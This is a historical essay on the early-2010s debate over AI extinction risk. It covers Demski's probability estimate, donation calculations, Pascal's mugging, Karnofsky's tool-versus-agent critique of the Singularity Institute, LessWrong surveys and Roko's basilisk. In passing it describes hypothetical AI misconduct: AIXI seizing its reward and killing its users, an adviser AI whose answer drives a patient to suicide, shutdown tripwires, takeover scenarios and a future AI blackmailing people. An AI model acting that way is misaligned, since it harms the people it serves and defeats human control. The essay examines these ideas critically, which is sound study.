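Most respondents gave a number without saying how they reached it, but Abram Demski, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, explained his reasoning.

Demski knew the argument well. He had once emailed Yudkowsky about their shared interest in logic, and Yudkowsky had telephoned him, explained the danger of AI, and asked whether he would publish the correct logic if he found it. Demski said yes, so they could not work together. (He later joined the institute's research staff.) For Kruel, he described a human-level AI that could cause extinction and estimated the chance of each of its features:

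| Feature | Chance |
|---|---|
| It has long-term goals of its own | 0.1 |
| Nobody has socialised it, as parents do a child | 0.1 |
| It works out how to use spare computers on the Internet | 0.9 |
| Its goals are very bad for humans | 0.5 |
| It has no equally capable peers | 0.1 |

Demski first multiplied .1 × .1 × .9 × .1 × .5 × .1 and got .000045. A LessWrong reader noticed that he had used six numbers for five features. Without the extra .1, the product is .00045, or about 1 in 2,200. Demski had described only one fairly narrow scenario, so he rounded the corrected figure up to .001 to allow for others.

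As with the six premises of the main argument, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes the earlier steps hold. Demski, who called his method naive, seems to have estimated each feature separately, but the features are connected. An AI with goals of its own may resist being socialised, and one with no peers has nobody to restrain it. Suppose the chance that it is unsocialised rises to 0.5 once it has its own goals, and the chance that it is alone also rises to 0.5. The product becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01125, or about 1 in 90. This is 25 times as high, even though the estimate of how often AIs have goals of their own is unchanged.

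Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps also understates the risk when some of the steps are unnecessary. Demski's scenario requires the AI to be alone, but he noted that many AIs could be just as deadly if most of them had bad goals. The probability of each alternative scenario has to be added to the total. Ten more scenarios as unlikely as the first would bring it to about half a per cent, five times the figure he rounded up to.

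The risk also depends on how many systems are built. If any one system has a .00045 chance of causing extinction, and people build a hundred such systems whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes extinction is about 4.4 per cent. The failures might not be independent, however, and Demski thought that having many AIs would make each of them safer, since they would need to cooperate.

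Demski was suspicious of his own answer, which was well below his earlier estimates even though he had tried harder then to show that AI was safe. He wondered whether he had found so many reasons for a low number because he had gone looking for them. Anyone can make a risk look tiny by dividing the story into more steps and giving each a modest probability, or make it look large by thinking of more ways for it to happen. His figures are more useful as a list of what he thought mattered, most of all that AIs would be numerous, trained among people and dependent on cooperation.

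### "A wacky letter"

Some LessWrong members criticized Kruel's approach. One complained that he did not understand the institute's claims and wrote to researchers "in a style that looks crankish". The member could hardly think of a better way to prejudice them than a wacky letter full of unconnected, absurd-sounding claims. Another found some of the questions cringe-inducing but liked the interviews. Kruel answered that he had asked for advice before writing to anyone, that Muehlhauser had listed the interviews among useful jobs for volunteers, and that he had never claimed to represent the institute. He said nobody could put these questions to a lot of researchers without sounding a bit wacky. The only alternatives he saw were sending them the Sequences, which they had no reason to read, or simply trusting Yudkowsky.

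Kruel's critics had a point about the wording of his questions. An early version asked for the probability of extinction given "badly done AI", by which he meant an AGI that could modify itself and was not provably safe. Demski remarked that programs fitting that description arguably existed already and had done little harm. The early version also set no time limit, which may be why Nilsson supplied his own. Kruel revised the questions as he went, partly in response to the forum, so respondents did not all answer the same question and averaging their answers would not make sense. Gacs, a computer scientist, had not read Ray Kurzweil's optimistic books about the Singularity but thought the questions came from them. A quick "near zero" from someone in that position is a first impression of the claim, and weak evidence about whether the argument for it holds up.

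Another problem with the sample is that people chose whether to reply, and AI Impacts gives no response rate. It classified the 27 respondents with detailed enough predictions as ten AGI researchers, thirteen other AI researchers, one futurist and three people who were none of these. AGI researchers were a tiny part of the field, and because they devote their careers to human-level AI, they are likely to expect it sooner than their colleagues do. The median dates are therefore probably too early to represent AI researchers in general.

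The bias in Kruel's sample could have overstated or understated researchers' concern about extinction. Researchers who thought the idea silly had little reason to spend an hour on a stranger's questionnaire. Eyal Dechter, who was working on an AI algorithm, wrote in *Is AI scary?* (2013) that he was "not remotely worried". He was responding to a *New York Times* article about the Singularity by the philosopher Huw Price. If many of the people who ignored Kruel shared Dechter's view, his respondents took the danger more seriously than their field did. But AGI researchers, who were overrepresented in the sample, also had a motive to call AGI safe. In 2012, Vincent Müller and Bostrom began a larger survey with fixed questions and a recorded response rate.

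## The case for donating and the 2012 dispute with GiveWell

Most of the researchers who answered Kruel thought extinction unlikely. The Singularity Institute, which depended on donations, could reply that preventing an unlikely catastrophe may still be the best use of money if enough lives depend on it. Its supporters tried to calculate how many lives a donation would save. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, explained why he would not recommend donating to the institute.

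### Lives per dollar

Bostrom gave the largest numbers. He calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, then 10^16 people (ten million billion) could still be born. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million would be worth 100 million of those lives on average. Muehlhauser quoted this reasoning to donors and added that the totals grow much larger if people settle the galaxy. On LessWrong, one defender of the institute's staff salaries argued that future intergalactic civilizations would think it stupid of humanity to have given the institute less than a million dollars a year.

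One reader on the forum objected that such calculations gave a person a hundred generations away the same weight as a person alive today. By that method, the reader argued, paying women to have babies would also count as saving lives.

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, offered a calculation that did not depend on counting future generations. She gave the opening and closing talks at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In the opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone and that a controlled one could save them. In the closing talk, she estimated how many lives a given amount of funding could save. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), who found the estimates "especially silly", reported two of her inputs, a 7 per cent risk from AI and about 7 billion lives. A reader later commented under a Singularity Institute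 (2011) fundraising appeal that her result was "something like 800 lives" for every $100 of funding or half a day of somebody's time.

The rest follows by arithmetic:

1. A 7 per cent chance of losing 7 billion people is an expected loss of 490 million lives.
2. To save 800 of them, $100 has to remove about one part in 610,000 of the danger.
3. If further money worked equally well, about $61 million would remove the danger completely.

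Salamon may have built the figure in step 2 from several smaller estimates. The calculation multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold change in any one of them changes the answer tenfold.

| Assumptions | Lives saved per $100 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Salamon's result | 800 | 12.5 cents |
| The risk is 0.7 per cent | 80 | $1.25 |
| $100 removes a tenth as much of the danger | 80 | $1.25 |
| Both of these changes | 8 | $12.50 |
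| Salamon's inputs, but with 10^16 lives at stake | about 1.1 billion | far below a cent |

Around 2012 GiveWell estimated that handing out mosquito nets saved a life for about $1,600. Salamon's estimate would have to be more than 12,800 times too high for the nets to be the better purchase. Whether that margin is large enough depends on which input is wrong. Her 7 per cent had some support. People at a conference on global catastrophes run by Bostrom's institute gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction caused by AI before 2100, although most were not AI specialists and all had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes. Her figure for the effect of $100 had no such support, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of 12,800 because nobody knows how to solve the problem the money is for. If the work the money paid for made disaster more likely, the same calculation would give the number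 of deaths each donation caused.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, another LessWrong estimate, was based on how many researchers a dollar could persuade to take safety seriously. It multiplied three in a billion by 7 billion people and reported a little over two lives per dollar, but the correct product is 21.

Salamon told her audience not to trust her figures too much and to recalculate carefully if the stakes looked high. She also said the bargain seemed robust, and that assuming a slow takeoff might lower the result only about tenfold. Under the 2011 appeal, which quoted Peter Thiel calling the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy", a reader named Peter Wildeford wrote that he would give it his money if the claim of eight lives per dollar was true. Another reader thought any rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong. When Kruel publicised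 the figure again in 2013, Muehlhauser said he definitely did not think it was robust. Salamon agreed, saying the question now looked more complicated to her and her estimate of what a donation achieved was lower, though still high.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky had pointed out a fault in this style of reasoning in a 2007 post. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a larger number. If the number grows faster than his story loses credibility, the expected deaths outweigh any sum he demands, and someone who simply maximises expected value has to pay. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God, and presented it as an unsolved problem, not as a reason to pay.

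To solve this problem, Hanson suggested that the chance of your being able to decide the fate of *N* others should shrink roughly in proportion to *N*, because very few people can ever be in that position. Raising the number of people threatened would then not make the threat more compelling. Applied strictly, the same penalty would weaken any claim that a few donors can decide whether 10^16 people get to live.

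*Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes a critic who applied the worry about Pascal's mugging to the institute. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, a $1,000 gift that lowers the risk by 10^-17 saves 10^35 lives on average, while one that lowers it by 10^-65 saves practically nobody. The critic complained that both probabilities are "literally just made up". They are, but the problem remains even if nobody knows which is right, because a donor who thought the two figures equally likely would still expect to save half of 10^35 lives.

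Yudkowsky denied that his case needed any of this. In a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez, he said the chance of badly made AI wiping people out was easily above 10 per cent, and that if someone could show it was below 1 per cent, he would turn to other neglected dangers first. Muehlhauser likewise said the institute did not think the probability of a large impact was tiny. One LessWrong contributor noted that governments already spend billions of dollars a year on biodefence and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and argued that a 9 per cent risk of extinction would therefore be far more than enough to justify spending on AI.

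These replies concern the chance of a catastrophe, but a donor also needs to know the chance that a donation prevents it, which is much smaller. By Salamon's figures, $100 lowers the probability of extinction by about one in nine million. Odds this small do not necessarily make the argument a Pascal's mugging. A voter in a closely fought American state has roughly similar odds of deciding a presidential election, and the donor's effect is small only because the work is split among so many people. The case for donating depends on whether the whole effort has a reasonable chance of succeeding, which a 10 per cent risk of extinction does not establish.

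Kruel raised this gap twice. In August 2010, before he began emailing researchers, he asked in a LessWrong post called *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* what data supported the probability estimates. (SIAI stood for the institute's full name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.) The estimates seemed to him to rest only on one another, without independent evidence. He also wondered why people who knew the argument, such as Vinge and Hanson, were not giving the institute everything they had. Hanson's reason is clear from the 2008 debate, in which he disputed the argument.

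Kruel's *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (March 2012) listed the claims a donor had to believe together. Fast self-improvement had to be possible, affordable and the normal result of building AGI. Friendly AI had to be a solvable problem, and the institute had to be able to help solve it without adding to the danger. If each of six such premises had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be 1 in 64. This weakens the case for donating only for someone who already refuses to let enormous stakes outweigh low odds, as in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, because one sixty-fourth of 7 billion lives is still more than 100 million.

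Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, tried in 2011 to say exactly why a person should not pay. Suppose that the value of giving to different charities follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a typical spread of 1. Somebody now estimates that one charity is worth *X*, with a margin of error as large as *X* itself. Combining the estimate with what was known beforehand gives a best guess of

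*X* / (1 + *X*²)

An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, one of 10 to about 0.1, and one of 1,000 to 0.001. More extreme claims therefore deserve less money, provided that their margins of error grow too. The result also depends on the bell curve, which makes extraordinary charities almost impossible from the start. GiveWell's own work suggested that some charities were at least many times better than the rest. If a few are thousands of times better, large estimates should shrink less.

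### Karnofsky's verdict

On its blog, GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the topic, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. People kept asking him to evaluate it. On 11 May 2012 he posted his full answer on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, after reading most of the Sequences and letting Muehlhauser review a draft. He hoped the post would change his mind, improve the institute, or move its money elsewhere. LessWrong readers eventually gave it 329 points, compared with 70 for Muehlhauser's reply.

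Karnofsky accepted more of the Singularity Institute's argument than Kruel did. He listed familiar doubts about whether AGI was near, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people or bargain with them, and said he would find the institute's case strong if these were the only objections. His main objections were to the institute's proposed solution.

One of Karnofsky's objections was that a Friendly AI would itself be extraordinarily dangerous. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligence, had what it considered an airtight argument that the machine's goals were Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most capable people to check the argument. He put the chance of a disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the machine on, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He wrote that complex plans usually fail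 when nobody can test them along the way. He also quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who said that after decades of practice cryptographers still publish security proofs that contain mistakes or define security wrongly.

Karnofsky used the institute's own teaching, that humanity would get only one attempt, as an argument against its plan to make that attempt. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard but replied that not trying would be worse. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could be 90 per cent sure that so many capable people would all miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so, and that with two hundred years to work on the problem and no penalty for wrong guesses, he would be "pretty relaxed". That is a reasonable answer to somebody who thinks the task impossible, but Karnofsky was worried about the penalty for a wrong guess.

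### Could AI be a tool?

Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of machine. Google Maps considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't trying to get anyone anywhere, so it has no reason to trick the user into taking its advice. He called such a program a tool, and described how it differs from an agent by giving the instructions for each:

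- **Agent.** Calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the data. Then carry out that action.
- **Tool.** Make the same calculation. Then show the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from what the institute called an Oracle AI. In the discussions he had seen, an Oracle was either an agent with its own goals that its makers had locked in a box, or an agent carefully designed to want to answer questions. A tool would not want anything, so although it could misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, it would not try to deceive anyone. Since nearly all software could run this way, he thought people should expect AGI to do so as well. A tool as capable as an AGI could then help its makers work out how to build a safe agent and test their ideas before building it. Omohundro's paper on AI drives did not answer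 this objection, because it defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts on them.

Karnofsky first worked out the idea in a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Karnofsky anticipated several objections. One was that a self-improving AI must be an agent, and he answered that a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. Another was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do this was unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that security measures would be more useful against such a person.

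Yudkowsky answered in June with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, to which Muehlhauser and Shulman contributed. He examined a short program that Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn. The program predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the action with the best score. Yudkowsky called four of its parts "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how they would work.

The program has to understand what the user wants, and it needs a model of the world good enough to predict what any action would do. It also needs a way to search the possible actions, because no computer can try them all. Computer scientists took thirty years to produce a program that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, so a machine that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code. Lastly, the program has to explain its answer. Deep Blue's reason for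 moving a pawn was a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the resulting protein folds as predicted.

Requiring plans that people can understand leaves a problem, because a machine that chooses its words for their effect on the listener is already acting on that person. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and very near, and the patient commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, so the machine has followed every instruction. Yudkowsky thought that "just make suggestions" was only an English phrase, and that the difficulty lay in turning it into mathematics.

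He also denied that software normally asks before it acts. A car doesn't consult the driver about its fuel mixture, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds. People notice the programs that ask them things and forget the rest. A systems administrator made a similar point in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*: when a script answers a question reliably, he gives it the power to act on the answer, so that it stops bothering him. (AI companies later did the same with chatbots.)

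Karnofsky tried to make the proposal more precise with AIXI, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and picks the actions that should earn the most reward. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. Karnofsky imagined a practical version that would only print its plan. People would question it about the consequences, adjust its aims until the plan looked safe, and then carry it out by other means.

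Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's goals can refer only to its own inputs. A user could ask it for a plan that makes its sensors report a cure, but not for a plan that cures anyone. Users also couldn't rely on inspecting its model of the world, because the model might have no parts that people would recognise. He said nobody had solved the problem of giving such a system a goal about the outside world, even for a toy universe.

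That problem is just as serious for an agent, so it is no argument for building one. Yudkowsky showed that Karnofsky had made tools sound simpler than they are, and that a very capable adviser could do harm through its advice. He did not show that tools were as dangerous as agents, and he told commenters that he did not mean to deny some difference in safety. He allowed that a tool might be the right design, but argued that choosing it would take the kind of specialists the institute wanted to employ. Karnofsky had claimed only that tools were much safer than agents and that people could learn from them as they went. On that narrower claim, he had the stronger argument. Muehlhauser's strongest reply was about incentives. Even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. But this does not answer Karnofsky's question about reckless programmers.

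### A scenario with too many details

Karnofsky's remaining objection was to planning so far ahead. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem irrelevant or meaningless. Specialised programs might first change the world so much that nobody would need the old theory. Programmers might also find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were the same job, since they judged an assistant such as Apple's Siri by whether it helped. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Tallinn had suggested developing "tripwires", hidden mechanisms to shut down an AGI that misbehaved. Karnofsky said that some of the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before anyone was using the Internet.

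Muehlhauser replied with a less detailed scenario. Machines would eventually do most tasks because they are easy to copy and modify, but they would not necessarily do what people want. Research could improve the odds, and it should start right away because it might take a long time. He wrote that none of this required a hard takeoff, though the institute's name and Yudkowsky's writings had led many people to think it did. Even without an intelligence explosion, the change could be quick if powerful hardware was already in use when somebody found the right software, because billions of copies could then start running almost at once.

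This version is easier to accept than the 2008 version because it has fewer parts that could be wrong. But if machines take over most work gradually, people may have more than one chance to correct them, and a donor has less reason to believe that a small group in California must solve the problem first.

### Doubts about the organization

Karnofsky kept a separate list of complaints about the institute itself, which would have counted against it even if every argument about AI were sound:

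- **Endorsements.** He knew of no public statement in which a well-known supporter such as Thiel or Kurzweil agreed with the institute's specific views. Thiel's praise in the 2011 appeal did mention research on making AI "friendly to humans rather than hostile", but it said nothing about extinction by default.
- **Achievements.** Staff and supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people. Karnofsky wanted evidence, such as successful businesses or prizes, and saw little of it.
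- **Activities.** The institute aimed to make AI safe but spent much of its time on other things. In Karnofsky (2011), notes from a GiveWell interview with its staff, the first project listed is a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet.
- **Theft.** In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080.

Muehlhauser conceded much of this before the post appeared. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. In public he added that two former employees had taken the money, that courts had ordered them to repay it, and that several people now checked the accounts. When he became director, he telephoned the institute's advisers, and most said nobody there had asked for their advice before. Many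 of his improvements came directly from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

They defended the rest. Muehlhauser said that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that rationality only weakly predicted worldly success. It had concentrated on building a movement because at first it lacked the few million dollars a year that serious research would need, and mathematicians who cared about the problem.

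Karnofsky answered that the institute had to choose between two accounts of its mission. If the mission was to develop a theory of Friendliness, outsiders could judge its progress. If it was to reduce the risks of AI by whatever means seemed best, as the replies implied, donors had to trust the staff's general ability, and the institute needed a more impressive record. Wei Dai asked him to describe an organization that would pass this test and to estimate how likely one was to appear within ten years if donors held back their money. Some readers were already satisfied, and the first comments under Muehlhauser's reply announced gifts of $3,000 and $1,100.

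### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that he found reducing existential risk a promising cause and would investigate it. In a recorded conversation in January 2014, he still framed the subject somewhat differently from the institute (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). He preferred to speak of "global catastrophic risks", a wider class that includes disasters humanity would survive, and he doubted that a sharp line separated these from existential risks.

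By 2016 he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, and had made the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities. That September he published the essay *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and AI was one of the three. In 2012 he had counted the lack of impressive endorsements against the institute. He now believed that no academic field had real expertise in these risks, so there was no established group of experts whose silence could count as evidence. He was surprised that such an important subject had received so little attention, and he gave much of the credit for what it had received to people in and around the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

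His opinion of the organization changed less. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute, by then called MIRI, $500,000, and published strong reservations about its technical research along with the grant.

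## What forum readers believed and how outsiders saw them

LessWrong readers gave Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute far more votes than Muehlhauser's defence of it. This doesn't fit many outsiders' belief that everyone on the site expected AI to kill them. The forum's own surveys are a better test of that belief. Scott Alexander, who posted there as Yvain and later wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, ran one in 2009 and another each year from 2011 to 2014.

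### Disease came first

Starting in 2011, Alexander published respondents' answers to a question about which of eight disasters was most likely to "wipe out greater than 90% of humanity" before 2100.

| Year | Respondents | Named unfriendly AI | Named an engineered pandemic | Median date for the Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – | – | 2067 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 16.5% | 17.8% | 2080 |
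| 2012 | 1,195 | 13.5% | 23% | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 14.2% | 22.8% | about 2090 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 16.2% | 20.6% | 2090 |

In *2011 Survey Results*, AI came second, 14 votes behind engineered pandemics. It fell to third in the next two years, behind environmental collapse as well, and was second again in *2014 Survey Results*, five votes ahead of nuclear war. An even split among the eight disasters would have given each 12.5 per cent, and AI was never far above that.

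Most readers also expected humanity to reach 2100 without such a disaster. The median estimate of the chance was 80 per cent in all five surveys, though a quarter of respondents in 2014 put it at 55 per cent or lower.

In 2014 readers rated MIRI's mission higher than its effectiveness, with averages of 3.90 and 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the roughly 1,000 people who reported their donations that year, at least three-quarters had given nothing to MIRI or its sister organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. A few people gave large amounts, which raised the average to $512.

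Opinion was more one-sided on takeoff speed. Alexander's first survey, taken a few months after the foom debate and reported in *Survey Results*, asked about the Singularity. Of the 114 people with an opinion, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 Hanson's. Another 52 didn't take a side.

### What the question measured

These figures count only the risk each reader thought most likely, so more than one reader in six may have worried about AI. A reader who gave an engineered pandemic a 6 per cent chance of killing nearly everyone and AI a 5 per cent chance would be counted under the pandemic. A reader who gave AI half a per cent and everything else less would be counted under AI, despite giving it a tenth of the probability that the first reader did.

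The question was also about likelihood, not importance. When one member remarked that the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, others pointed out that a person could think an AI disaster half as likely as nuclear war and still consider it much worse. A plague that killed 95 per cent of humanity would count as a disaster in the survey, but if the survivors rebuilt, it would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

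The 2100 cutoff also made respondents less likely to choose AI. In 2014, a quarter of the people who gave a date for the Singularity put it at 2150 or later, and one respondent in 2011 had put it at 2350. People who expected it that late could believe that AI would eventually be the greatest danger and still answer "pandemic", because they expected a pandemic sooner.

Alexander's wording could explain some of the movement in the Singularity dates, but probably not the shift to later ones. Early versions of the question didn't make clear whether respondents should allow for the chance that the Singularity never happens. A later version told them to assume that it will, which should have produced earlier dates, but the median still moved later. In 2011 Alexander also checked whether mentioning 2100 in the disaster question had influenced people's dates. He changed the order of the questions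 after 104 responses and found no significant difference.

### The Oxford conference

Another group had answered similar questions before LessWrong existed. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the best guesses of people at a conference on such risks in Oxford that July. Their survey is the source of the 5 per cent risk from AI that lent some support to Salamon's estimate. These are some of the medians for disasters before 2100:

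| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The AI row is unusual because its last two figures are the same. The participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, but they expected some people to survive most plagues and nuclear wars. These figures are medians of separate answers, so they only suggest what any one person believed. If LessWrong's readers agreed, AI would have ranked higher as a threat in Alexander's surveys if he had asked about extinction.

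The two groups' overall estimates were close. The median at the Oxford conference was 19 per cent for human extinction, and the median among LessWrong readers was 20 per cent for a disaster that kills more than nine people in ten. Extinction is the stricter condition, so the forum's readers were, if anything, slightly less pessimistic than the conference participants.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, and if some of those meant zero, leaving them out would have raised the medians. Asking about a long list of specific disasters can also make each one seem more likely. The participants were also self-selected, since they had chosen to attend.

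### Readers and believers

LessWrong's survey respondents were also self-selected, though in a different way. In 2014 they were 87 per cent male, with an average age just under 28, and more than a third were students. Only 42 worked on AI. About 35 per cent read the site without having an account, and 7 per cent had never heard of the Sequences. In 2012 Alexander noticed that some of his friends close to the community hadn't known there was a survey. His figures therefore describe the site's readers, and only a small share of them wrote most of its posts about AI.

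One member, commenting under *2011 Survey Results*, combined three measures of commitment into a single score for 822 respondents: time in the community, how much of the Sequences they had read, and karma, the points that users earn from other users' votes. People with higher scores more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely disaster, expected the Singularity sooner, and gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 safely. Reading the Sequences may have persuaded them, or people who already found the argument convincing may have been more likely to stay.

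The 2014 data show the same pattern, although Alexander thought otherwise. People who agreed with MIRI's mission gave lower figures for "P Global Catastrophic Risk", which he found weird. But that label almost certainly refers to the chance of *avoiding* a catastrophe, as in earlier years, when the median was also 80 per cent. Read that way, MIRI's supporters saw more danger, as one would expect. The correlation was weak (−0.174), with people's opinion of the mission accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in their estimates.

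Alexander found signs of a shared outlook, which he called an "Agrees with the Sequences" factor. People who approved of MIRI's mission were also more likely to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended at length, and to think that doctors might one day revive people whose bodies had been frozen. The correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Some readers therefore tended to agree with Yudkowsky about many things, including AI, but they were not clearly separate from the rest of the readership.

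### Harry Potter and the new arrivals

Many readers had come for something other than AI. From 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015, Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in chapters. It is a long piece of fan fiction in which Harry, raised by a scientist, arrives at the school of magic and starts running experiments.

The story soon became one of the main routes to LessWrong. In 2011, 18 per cent of survey respondents said it had brought them to the site, and the figure rose to 22 per cent in 2012, 24 per cent in 2013 and 26 per cent in 2014. Over the same years, the share who had been around since Overcoming Bias halved, from 28 to 14 per cent. Respondents who had followed the foom debate as it happened were therefore a shrinking minority, which may be one reason fear of AI did not become more common as the site grew.

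Yudkowsky told Baez in 2011 that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics of rational thinking. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the organization through the Harry Potter story.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known post on LessWrong made an argument that its readers rejected. A user called Roko published it on 23 July 2010. The post was about donating to reduce existential risk, and it drew on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* describes it in detail.

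The background is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both betray, each gets $1. If only one betrays, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Betraying pays more whatever the other player does, so it is the right choice under standard decision theory, and two players who follow that theory get $1 each. But exact copies will always make the same choice, so they would do better to cooperate. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory under which such players can cooperate, because each treats the other's choice as a reflection of its own.

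Roko pointed out that the two players might live at different times:

1. A future AI follows a rule of punishing people who did not help to create it.
2. Someone alive today works out that the AI will follow this rule.
3. The threat now affects that person's behaviour, although the AI does not exist yet.

Roko then supposed that the AI was Friendly. It could prevent a great deal of suffering by arriving sooner, so it might have a reason to punish anyone who knew about existential risks and had not given all their spare income to reducing them. People who had never thought about such an AI would be safe, because a threat cannot influence someone who doesn't know about it. Since reading the argument was supposed to put the reader in danger, the idea later became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

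Roko offered this as a reason not to build an AI with the goals Yudkowsky had in mind. Other users replied that the AI, once it existed, would have no reason to carry out the threat, because torturing people for what they did in the past would use up resources and gain it nothing. Yudkowsky later added that no human could predict a future AI in enough detail for the blackmail to work, and that the AI would do better to let people believe in the threat without carrying it out.

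At the time, though, he called Roko an idiot, wrote partly in capital letters that people should not think in such detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, deleted the post and banned the subject. The ban lasted for years, drew attention to the idea, and kept people who thought the argument was wrong from explaining why on their own site.

There is very little evidence that LessWrong's members as a whole believed in the basilisk, although outsiders concluded that they did. Roko mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who had had terrible nightmares, and Gwern, a long-standing member, thought that only a few users took the idea very seriously. Outsiders had more reason to think that Yudkowsky believed in it, since his comment had said that the post might give superintelligences a motive to do terrible things. Alignment Forum quotes his later explanation that he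 thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but that some variant might be dangerous. He was also shocked that anyone who believed they had found a harmful idea would publish it.

The basilisk episode damaged the case about AI by making the community's fears look like a religion with its own hell. Yudkowsky had spent years replacing the hateful machines of fiction with an indifferent one that kills people for their atoms, but the basilisk judges people individually and tortures them for failing to serve it. Critics still use it, as *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* does against Yudkowsky's 2025 book.

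### RationalWiki and the press

Most people who heard about the basilisk in its first few years heard about it from RationalWiki, a sarcastic website that debunks pseudoscience and religious fundamentalism. RationalWiki had started a page about LessWrong in May 2010, before Roko's post. A few months after the post was deleted, an anonymous editor added that the forum was suppressing an idea too horrible to know about, and wrote, "Yes they really do believe that." Later editors thought Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's project, when he had been attacking it.

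RationalWiki granted that LessWrong at its best was thoughtful and original, but found the community insular, fond of its own jargon, and attached to ideas that often conflicted with science. Its article on *Roko's basilisk* eventually included Yudkowsky's side, along with his admission that removing the post had been "a huge mistake".

Forum members disagreed about how fair RationalWiki's criticism was. In the thread *RationalWiki's take on LW*, one said the articles hadn't seemed unduly biased to him, unless snark counted as bias. Another thought the site used foolish conservatives to discredit everyone on the right and paid too little attention to liberals' mistakes. A member who wrote for RationalWiki told the forum not to take the site so seriously, and said LessWrong had noticed it only because hardly anyone else had bothered to write about LessWrong. After the webcomic xkcd mentioned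 the basilisk in 2014, a commenter in *Today's xkcd* said Yudkowsky could not complain about people learning of it from RationalWiki, because he had censored the subject himself.

Press coverage before 2014 was rare and mostly about the people involved. The New Atlantis described a panel at the 2009 Singularity Summit where speakers said when they had first wanted to change the world. Yudkowsky answered with a shrug that "it never occurred to me not to save the world".

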